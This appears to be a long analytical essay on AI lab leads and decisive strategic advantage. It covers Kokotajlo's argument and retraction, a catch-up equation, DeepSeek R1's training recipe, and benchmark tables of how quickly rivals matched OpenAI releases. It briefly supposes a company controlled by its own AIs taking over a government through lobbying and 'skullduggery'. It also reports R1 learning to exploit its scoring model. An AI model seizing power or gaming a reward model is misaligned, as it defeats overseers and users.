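Secret ideas can get out through leaks, spying, or products that are easy to copy. Kokotajlo thought these would speed up much less than AI research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. He noted that the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project. He also expected investors or governments to support a secretive project for about five years. DeepMind, for example, was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent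 company kept funding it.

The other projects could unite against the leader. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project that might gain a decisive advantage. But a coalition of many companies and states would be much less worrying than a single winner, so this reply weakens the original claim.

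### How large a lead would have to be

Kokotajlo based his estimate of a decisive lead on military history. He borrowed chess's Elo rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and aircraft improved so quickly that planes could easily defeat those built 30 years earlier. He concluded that at several points in the last three centuries, a great power 30 years ahead of its rivals could have conquered them.

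Thirty years of progress at the industrial-era rate would take 3 years at 10 times that speed and 0.3 years, or about 110 days, at 100 times. This is where his range of 0.3 to 3 years comes from.

The range rests on little historical evidence, and Kokotajlo said he was not a historian. His examples are mostly great powers, which already had large populations and industries. A company with a tiny share of the world's resources might need a much longer lead. A technological lead is also less useful without the supplies to use it. An army sent 30 years back in time would soon run short of fuel and spare parts.

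Kokotajlo's estimate also contains an arithmetic error. He described a future in which the leading AI companies "go quiet" about their research, and leaks and sales cut the front-runner's lead from a year to six months. He wrote that six months would then be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. But multiplying six months by 10 and by 100 gives 5 to 50 years, and only a lead of eighteen months would give 15 to 150. He treats a lead equivalent to 30 years as decisive, so a six-month lead would be decisive if progress ran at least 60 times faster, rather than the 20 times his published figures imply.

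### Why Kokotajlo withdrew the argument

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious problem, which he explained in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("soft takeoff" means gradual progress, and "DSA" means decisive strategic advantage). His argument needed a project to start with a lead of 0.3 to 3 years and keep it while the whole field sped up. He had assumed this was fairly likely because the leader's hoard would keep growing. But a growing hoard does not guarantee that the lead stays the same length in time.

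A clock-time lead is how far behind the follower is in time, and an idea lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has that the follower lacks. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate up the ramp, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first.

Suppose every project keeps all its ideas secret and doubles its stock of ideas every year. If the leader has 200 ideas and the follower has 100, the follower is one year behind. Three years later, the leader has 1,600 and the follower has 800. The gap has grown eightfold, from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. If a one-year lead is worth more when progress is faster, the leader is now in a much stronger position.

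Real projects share many ideas, though. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind providing most of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks greatly, because the wind soon carries the second car to where the first one was.

For example, suppose a leader has kept 100 ideas secret and the rest of the field produces 200 a year, all of which the follower can use. If any 100 new ideas are as good as the leader's, the follower needs six months to catch up. If the field speeds up to 2,000 ideas a year, the follower needs only 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

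How hard that is depends on the leader's share of progress. Suppose the leader also uses the 2,000 public ideas, and the follower discovers nothing in private. If the leader finds 10% of its new ideas itself, it adds about 220 a year to its hoard and needs about four years to grow the hoard from 100 to 1,000 ideas. If it finds 30% itself, it adds about 860 a year and needs just over one year. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

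Without such a large share, Kokotajlo wrote, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He recommended leaving his 2019 post out of a collection of that year's best writing. One reader objected that the post's main claim, that gradual progress can still produce a decisive advantage, still held. Kokotajlo agreed that this could still happen, but thought the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion".

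### Does power follow ideas or time?

Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate rivals should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in clock time. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". It assumed that power comes from a lead in time, and that the lead needed shrinks as progress speeds up. He thought a better model would start from ideas. Supporting that model would require evidence that the years of lead needed for dominance had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas produced per year.

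The retraction alone does not show that faster progress makes leads harmless. In the example above, the follower's delay fell from six months to 18 days, but the leader still had the same 100 secret ideas. If those ideas include a way to disable an enemy's defences, an 18-day lead could be as dangerous as a six-month one. But the ideas do not become more powerful merely because everyone else is moving faster.

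Combining Kokotajlo's two assumptions gives the same result. At the original speed, the leader is six months ahead and needs to be 30 years ahead for a decisive lead, so it has one sixtieth of what it needs. At ten times the speed, it is 18 days ahead and needs to be three years ahead, which is again one sixtieth. Faster progress helps the leader only if it also makes more secret discoveries, as happens when every project keeps all its discoveries secret.

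R1's 130-day lag is a single measurement, made at 2024's pace of progress. The table shows how that lag could change if progress sped up, under two opposite assumptions about followers.

| Speed compared with 2024 | Progress in the lead if the lag stays at 130 days | Length of the lag if followers speed up equally |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.36 years at the 2024 pace | 130 days |
| 10 times | 3.6 years | 13 days |
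| 100 times | 36 years | 1.3 days |

If followers speed up as much as the leader, the lead stays at 0.36 years of progress at the 2024 rate, and premise 5 looks safe. If the lag stays at 130 days, the leader eventually gets decades of progress ahead, and the premise fails. The outcome would probably fall between the two. A lab with AI researchers could work out a rival's method much faster than DeepSeek did, but it would still have to wait for chips to arrive and training runs to finish. The R1 case doesn't show which of these delays would matter most, because DeepSeek's and OpenAI's researchers were working at about the same speed.

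Another commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that technological progress might speed up more than the social processes that spread technology, such as leaks and espionage. That would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would happen to some extent, but did not know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions.

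A third commenter pointed out that progress may come in bursts. The first ideas in a new field are usually the easiest to find, so whoever opens the field gains a lot quickly before progress slows. Different projects would pull ahead in different abilities at different times. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many abilities, these bursts might average out and leave the projects fairly evenly matched. The case of o1 fits the burst pattern quite well, since OpenAI found an easy new source of gains in reasoning and led in that one ability for a while.

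Kokotajlo also doubted that a project needs to be strong enough to defeat a government in open war. He imagined a company, probably already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery". That might require a smaller lead, but his 30-year benchmark comes from wars, so it is little help in estimating how much smaller.

His later work still treats leads of a few months as important. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a fictional account of rapid AI progress in which the leading company focuses on AIs that can speed up AI research. Its competitors are 3 to 9 months behind, which is around the low end of the range in his 2019 post.

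### An equation for catching up

In Kokotajlo's model, the follower can use published ideas but must rediscover any that the leader keeps secret. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model in which knowledge also flows directly from the leader to the follower. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan examines how long two rival countries could rely on an agreement to pause AI development. The answer depends on how quickly the country behind could catch up if it broke the agreement.

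Gan measures capability on a scale that starts at 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and ends at 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With *L* for the leader's capability and *B* for the follower's, the equation is:

dB/dt = a · e^(γt) · φ(B)/φ(0) + δ · max(L − B, 0)

The left-hand side is the follower's speed, meaning how much capability it gains per month. The first term on the right is what it achieves through its own research, and the second is what it picks up from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. The symbols are:

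- *t* is time in months.
- *a* is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, for a follower whose capability is 0.
- *γ* is the rate at which the follower's research capacity grows as it gets more compute. Gan sets it so that capacity doubles every year, assuming that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research.
- *φ(B)* is how productive research is with AI of capability *B*. Dividing it by *φ(0)* compares this with the starting point of the scale. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1, because better AI helps to build better AI.
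- *δ* is the share of the gap between leader and follower that diffusion closes each month.
- *max(L − B, 0)* is the size of the gap, or zero if the follower has overtaken the leader and has nothing left to learn from it.

Gan chose the numbers so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. To meet both conditions, diffusion must close 10.6% of the gap each month. The follower starts at −0.058, just below the bottom of the scale. In the first month it gains about 0.0062 from diffusion and 0.0014 from its own research, so diffusion from the leader accounts for 81% of its initial progress.

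A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. When the gap has halved, the follower gains half as much from the leader each month, and near the end it relies almost entirely on its own slower research. If the leader keeps advancing, there is always more to copy, so the follower can stay about six months behind and reach today's frontier in about six months.

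The 81% follows from the chosen targets, and nobody has measured it. In a simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research does not speed up, a 12-month catch-up time implies that diffusion supplies 94% of initial progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. Gan took both targets from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. The model therefore shows what the group's judgments imply but is not independent evidence for them.

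### What faster progress does in this model

If the leader's speed and the follower's own research speed are both constant, the gap settles at the size where diffusion narrows it as fast as the leader's extra speed widens it. That size is the difference between the two speeds divided by *δ*, so the gap doubles if the difference doubles and halves if the rate of diffusion doubles. Diffusion stops when the leader and follower are level, so however much of it there is, the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research.

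Under Gan's assumptions, the follower's own research would run at about 13% of the leader's full speed if both had equal capability on the same date. The leader could stay ahead indefinitely by using about 0.86% of its compute for research, compared with 50% at full speed. But the follower would then nearly catch up, so the lead would be worth very little.

A race at full speed ends differently. The leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months and covers the second half of the scale in only about three. Solving the equation month by month with Gan's numbers puts the follower at about 0.35 when the leader reaches 1. The capability gap has grown from 0.058 to about 0.65, yet the follower is at a level the leader passed only about five months earlier. Much as with Kokotajlo's two cars, the distance grows enormously while the time between them changes little. Here a five-month lag means that the leader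 has AI better than any human scientist while the follower is only about a third of the way there.

The same equation also shows how a lead measured in calendar time can shrink. If both countries pause, the capability gap stays fixed, but both keep adding computers. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would catch up in 12 months. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 if it waited two. The leader has less time to react the longer the pause lasts, even though its advantage in capability is unchanged.

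Keeping secrets extends a lead more in a race than when the leader pauses. Gan calculates that halving diffusion would lengthen the time needed to catch a stationary leader from 12 months to 14.9. Eliminating diffusion, with everything else unchanged, would lengthen it to about 20 months. In a full-speed race with no diffusion, the follower would reach the end of the scale about 31 months after the leader, instead of a few months after. That estimate is probably too high for a real company, since a follower that could no longer copy would put more effort into its own research and could still learn from other competitors.

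The follower's own compute matters too. In a variation where it has as much compute as the leader and gets nothing by diffusion, a follower six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. A secret method would give much less protection against such a rival than against one with few chips. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled two competing economies to find out when economic feedback turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. Its model includes gaps in hardware and in how intensively each side uses AI, as well as in the quality of the technology.

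The least certain part of Gan's equation is the assumption that *δ* never changes. In the equation, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, even if research becomes ten times faster and whether or not the leader releases its models. If AI also made copying faster, the follower would end up much closer behind. If the leader stopped publishing, selling and announcing its work, *δ* would fall, and an initial lead of a few months could grow to years.

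## What the replicators copied: a simple recipe and the know-how behind it

How fast a method spreads depends partly on how much there is to copy. DeepSeek's recipe for R1 has few parts, and most of them were public before OpenAI announced o1. But DeepSeek could use the recipe only because it had a strong base model, tens of thousands of problems a computer could grade, and software that could run the training. If rivals struggle to reproduce those things, a developer might keep a long lead even though its methods leak.

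### A base model and problems a computer can mark

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. The text contained a lot of mathematics and code, so V3-Base could occasionally solve a hard problem, and it scored 15.6% on the 2024 AIME at the start of reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a model like this already produces plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can find the good ones and make them more common.

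DeepSeek also needed problems, and the revised version of its paper lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A program marks each answer by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code on test cases. In mathematics, a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, regardless of the reasoning. DeepSeek left out proofs because a program can't easily tell whether a proof is right.

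The company first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero without giving it any worked solutions to imitate. A short prompt instructed the model to reason before answering and to mark where its reasoning began and ended. The model earned a separate reward for following this format.

### Learning from sixteen attempts

R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each problem. DeepSeek then used a rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

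A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here *r_i* is the reward for attempt *i*, *mean(r)* is the average reward of all 16 attempts, and *std(r)* is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how much they vary. *A_i* is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce ones with a negative advantage.

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, and we ignore the reward for format, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

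| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, treats this as one of GRPO's main limitations. A developer therefore has to find problems that are hard for its current model but not impossible. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single success in 16 attempts counts more than twice as much as each of four successes would.

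GRPO then changes the model's weights to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all attempts and problems:

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

- *ρ* is how much more likely the updated model is to produce the attempt than the model that wrote it. A value of 2 means twice as likely.
- *clip* keeps *ρ* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the model gains nothing more from a good attempt once it has become sufficiently likely. This stops one batch of problems from changing the model too much.
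- *D* measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set *β* to 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy every 400 steps.

Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in total. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME. Its answers had become much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the right format, so the model had learned to check its work because doing so led to more correct answers.

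### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was awkward to use. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was poor at ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. **Starter examples.** DeepSeek trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions. It made most of them from R1-Zero's correct attempts, which human annotators and other models rewrote in a conversational style.
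2. **Reinforcement learning on checkable problems.** This worked as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. **More examples.** The new model wrote several solutions to each problem and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. **Reinforcement learning on everything.** DeepSeek mixed checkable problems with general requests, and used separate models to score helpfulness and safety.

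The final stage took 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the last 400. When it used them for longer, the model learned to exploit the scoring model instead of giving better answers, so its reward kept rising while its results on Codeforces problems got worse. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that such scores are usable only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning robust.

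| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests (%) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

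The clean-up stages made R1 a much better assistant and a better contest programmer, but they improved its mathematics only a little, and R1 scored below R1-Zero in science. Most of o1's remarkable performance on the AIME therefore came from one stage of trial and error on problems with known answers.

### Why the recipe was easy to copy

The recipe has no hidden component that is hard to guess. DeepSeek tried adding a search through possible lines of reasoning, which some outsiders had suspected o1 of using, and a second model that graded each step. It gave up both, for reasons that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. It dropped the grader because in general reasoning it is hard to say what counts as a step or whether an unfinished step is right, and because a model trained against a grader learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Search failed because there are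 vastly more possible sentences than chess moves, and DeepSeek could not train a model that reliably guided the search.

GRPO also removes the second model that the older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. That model is usually about as large as the first. GRPO uses the average reward of the 16 attempts instead, which saves memory and compute.

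DeepSeek published GRPO in early 2024, in a paper on its DeepSeekMath model, months before OpenAI announced o1-preview. In his Interconnects post, Lambert described R1's first two stages as scaled-up versions of ideas that people had already discussed extensively. He concluded that "new technical recipes normally aren't moats", because a demonstration or a leak usually spreads the knowledge.

R1 is good evidence for that claim when researchers already have the ingredients and lack only proof that they work at scale. It is much weaker evidence when an advance depends on an idea nobody outside the company has had.

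### How fast the published recipe spread

Later projects could read the method that DeepSeek had worked out from what it already knew. By May 2025, four months after R1's release, *DeepDiver* (2025) had applied GRPO to searching the open web. By August, *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) was using it to train models to call other software. Both went beyond R1, which could not use tools.

Other researchers repaired or extended the recipe. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the Dr. GRPO method corrected a bias in GRPO that can favour longer answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) put tree search, which DeepSeek had abandoned, back into training. Its model beat the previous best of its size by 1.25 percentage points on average. By September 2025, *DeepSearch* could compare its model with small reasoning models from at least five other projects, including DeepScaleR and STILL-3.

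These projects show that the method spread within months, but not that their builders could match the leading laboratories. The models in DeepSearch's comparison have about 1.5 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. The builders also started from models that larger companies had pretrained.

DeepSeek's first paper left out many details that later appeared in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account published in Nature eight months after R1's release. Until then, anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to find them by experiment.

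### What a recipe does not hand over

Guo and colleagues list the keys to their result as hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough compute. They do not include the training rule. All three keys are expensive to assemble, and so is the base model that the recipe starts from.

DeepSeek took far longer to match GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, than to match o1. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and DeepSeek released V3, designed to rival GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1, about 28 months later, in December 2024. The comparison is rough, since V3 was stronger than the original GPT-4 and DeepSeek did not yet exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Even so, the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 measure only how long it took to add reasoning to what DeepSeek could already do. A company that could not build something like V3 would have needed much longer, unless another company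 gave it a base model.

Preparing good training problems also takes work. For one set of 7,655 programming problems, DeepSeek did not have the original test cases, so it used an older model to write programs that generated new ones. It kept only tests that accepted solutions known to be correct and caught solutions known to be wrong. Without such checks, a model can earn rewards for code that doesn't work.

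The same recipe was harder to apply to software engineering because checking answers was slow. Testing a change to a large program may require running all of it, which holds up training. DeepSeek had therefore done little training of this kind, and R1 was hardly better than V3 on software engineering tests.

The software that runs the training is another obstacle. DeepSeek split its system into four parts, which write the attempts, run the scoring models, check answers by rule, and update the weights. Checking is slow, so the system does it while other parts are working. It also moves each model out of the chips' memory when its part is finished, because the memory can't hold everything at once. None of these tricks is a great discovery, but a team without them would get fewer attempts from the same chips.

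Researchers also have to judge which experiments to run and when to give up on them. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on a smaller model and found that PPO did much worse when one setting was left at its default value of 0.95. When DeepSeek changed the setting to 1, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO. A team that had tried only the default would have misjudged the whole method. DeepSeek also found that the clipping limit *ε*, which it set to 10, mattered a great deal. If the limit was too low, much of the text contributed nothing to learning, and if it was too high, training could become unstable.

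A single number like this is easy to copy once someone publishes it. Until then, such know-how protects a developer only for as long as a competitor would need to find the same settings itself. A competitor can shorten that search by testing ideas on a smaller model first, as DeepSeek did with a 30-billion-parameter model before its full-sized run.

### How much a developer's private know-how is worth

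Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the advantage that developers get from things other than compute. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = b · log(c) + period + company + model

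The left-hand side stretches the score *y* so that gains near 0% and 100% count for more, and *c* is the compute used in training. The *period* term captures improvements that spread across the whole field, *company* captures how much better or worse a developer's models are than expected from their compute and date, and *model* is whatever remains. The equation's constant is omitted here. With the authors' estimate of 0.79 for *b*, ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

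Which company built a model explained 14% to 18% of the differences between models, and up to 34% in some subsets. Some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same score. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for company, date and compute, a model near the top of the range used its compute about 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Even an experienced developer evidently cannot repeat its best work at will, which fits the idea that luck and judgement about experiments matter.

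Among the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The top score in the data rose from 30.2%, for Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. The study estimates that the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than that. Company know-how added about a tenth as much as compute. The study concludes that no firm or country is likely to keep a dominant position without better access to compute.

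This supports the claim that algorithmic secrets alone won't secure a decisive lead, but only for ordinary language models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't cover the compute such models use while answering. When they included them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. R1 illustrates why, since it scored 79.8% on the AIME while V3, built on the same base model, scored 39.2%. This fits Amodei's account of how a new method behaves early on.

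The company effects are also a loose measure of secrets, because they include better data, good engineering and the use of a stronger model as a teacher, whose training compute is not counted. The compute figures for the largest closed models are outside estimates, although the main results held up without them. DeepSeek had the smallest advantage of the ten major developers, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small ones, which is too small to distinguish reliably from no advantage. This measure therefore does not capture whatever allowed DeepSeek to follow o1 so quickly.

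Scores with a maximum can also hide differences in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any test with an upper limit, the scores of cheap and expensive models eventually converge as both improve, because the better model cannot score above the maximum. In its example, the gap between models soon stops mattering to a software engineer who gives an AI assistant short tasks and cares only how often the result is right, while an engineer who wants the assistant to finish the longest task it can keeps benefiting from a stronger model. The near-tie between R1 and o1 on MATH, where both came close to full marks, is therefore weak evidence that the two laboratories were equally capable.

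### Know-how that walks out of the door

If the lasting advantage is know-how, rivals might get it by hiring the people who have it. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast* (Schneider and Hauser, 2024), Shawn Wang, a podcaster who follows AI engineering, said that ideas spread through San Francisco parties and former colleagues. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, which makes such hiring easier.

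Both thought the ability to train very large models was harder to transfer. Wang described it as hard-won expertise, often specific to one company's data centres, and doubted a thief could get much of it without the infrastructure. Fanelli said that outsiders can copy a finished product more easily than the process behind it, and that they soon fall behind again.

Their examples are mixed. The founders of Mistral, a French company, had worked on Meta's LLaMA models, and soon built one that was better for its size. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but at the time of the interview their model Claude was only about as good as GPT-3.5. Fanelli thought the difference depended on what the departing employees had worked on. Anthropic has since reached the frontier, so what its founders lacked in 2024 only delayed them. A few months before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, Wang and Fanelli also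 said that the gap between closed and open models was widening.

DeepSeek's paper shows that useful know-how can rest with very few people. It credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and Zhibin Gou with the large clipping limit. By the revised version, five of the listed authors had left the company, though none was among the 18 core contributors.

Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and could read the same papers, but Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. This suggests that chips and public recipes are not enough without experience. That summer Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other rivals on very large pay packages, which suggests that a rich company expects to be able to buy the experience it lacks.

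xAI is the better case against lasting know-how. Musk founded it in 2023, and by early 2025 its Grok 3 model was scoring close to the leaders on standard tests. It had hired experienced researchers and built one of the largest AI data centres in the world. The estimates in Mertens and colleagues imply that xAI got more from its compute than Meta did, about 13 times the efficiency of small developers against about 5, but the figure for xAI is very uncertain and the data end before Llama 4.

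A lack of engineering know-how therefore seems to delay a well-funded newcomer by a year or two, much longer than the 130 days DeepSeek needed. At the current pace of progress, that delay gives the leader a commercial advantage. If research sped up tenfold or more and newcomers still took as long to catch up, the lead would fall within the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo once thought would be decisive.

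## Whether o3 and its successors stayed ahead of the copiers

Gwern and Amodei both expected the gap that R1 had narrowed to widen again. The two years of releases since then are enough to check whether it did.

Developers choose which test results to publish, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

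### How far o3 was ahead of R1

Epoch's data of 1 September 2026 include both OpenAI's early reasoning models and DeepSeek's attempts to follow them.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
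| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 140.0–143.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 144.8–147.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 |

R1 scored about 4 points above o1-preview and 3 points below the full o1, which Epoch dates by its 17 December version. o3 scored 7.3 points above R1, or about six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. The intervals for the two models' scores do not overlap.

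DeepSeek took much longer to catch up with o3 than with o1-preview, which it had passed in 130 days. V3.2 came within 0.6 points of o3 after 229 days, close enough that the two may have been equally capable, but no DeepSeek model scored higher than o3 until V4-Pro, after 373 days. Both o3 delays would be 117 days longer if counted from OpenAI's announcement of the model in December 2024.

The main known difference between o1 and o3 is the amount of training. In its launch video for o3, OpenAI showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics exam against the compute spent on reinforcement learning. o3's training used about ten times as much of that compute as o1's. Over the whole chart, a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%. (R1's AIME score is for a different version of the exam and is not comparable.)

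If the extra compute accounts for most of the improvement, o3's lead came from scaling up what o1 had already done. Rivals who had read DeepSeek's paper knew the basic method and mainly needed chips and time. This supports Gwern's view that a gap can reopen even after rivals learn the method, but it is weak evidence that secrets can keep a developer ahead.

### Who matched each OpenAI release

The next table extends the comparison to OpenAI's later models. A model counts as a match if its ECI score is at least as high, and the lag is the number of days between the two releases. The table leaves out small models, the expensive "Pro" versions, and GPT-5.1, which scored slightly below GPT-5.

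| OpenAI model | Release | ECI | First rival to match it | Lag (days) | First open-weight model to match it | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 135.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 220 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 286 |
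| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 256 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 217 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 | Kimi K3 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 | Kimi K3 | 133 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 | None by 1 Sep 2026 | |
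| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Released 30 days earlier | None by 1 Sep 2026 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | | | | | |

The cells for GPT-6 Astra are empty because OpenAI began releasing it two days after the date of Epoch's data. Epoch's records don't make clear whether Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was open. If it was, it reached GPT-5's level 13 days before Kimi K2.6 did. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July and planned to release the weights at the end of the month, so its lags as an open model would be about two weeks longer than the table shows.

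Google or Anthropic was usually the first rival to match an OpenAI release. Both have large research teams and a great deal of compute, so they were probably developing similar models in parallel rather than copying OpenAI's. Google, Anthropic or DeepSeek matched every release except o3 within 130 days.

Open-weight models took longer to catch up. Their lag rose from 130 days for o1-preview to 286 for o3, as critics of the copying argument would expect, then fell to 133 for GPT-5.4. But the last three lags all depend on one strong model, Kimi K3, which matched three OpenAI releases at once. No open-weight model had matched GPT-5.5 when the data ended, 131 days after its release.

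A small difference in score can change these lags by months. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days after o3 and scored 146.9, 0.15 points below o3. If it had scored slightly higher, the lag listed for o3 would be 84 days instead of 216.

The measured time it took another developer to match o3 has changed each time Epoch AI has updated its index. Epoch AI's October 2025 scores gave o3 144.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of June 2025 146.1, so Google had matched o3 within 50 days. By May 2026, Epoch AI had raised o3's score to 147.3, just below Grok 4's 147.4, which made the lag 84 days. The September 2026 scores make it 216 days. The lag in the o3 row is therefore much less certain than it looks when given as an exact number of days.

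### Open models against closed ones

Averages over many models depend less on any one score. Epoch's October 2025 analysis found that, since January 2023, the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The May analysis put the lag behind closed models since January 2026 at four months and 8 points.

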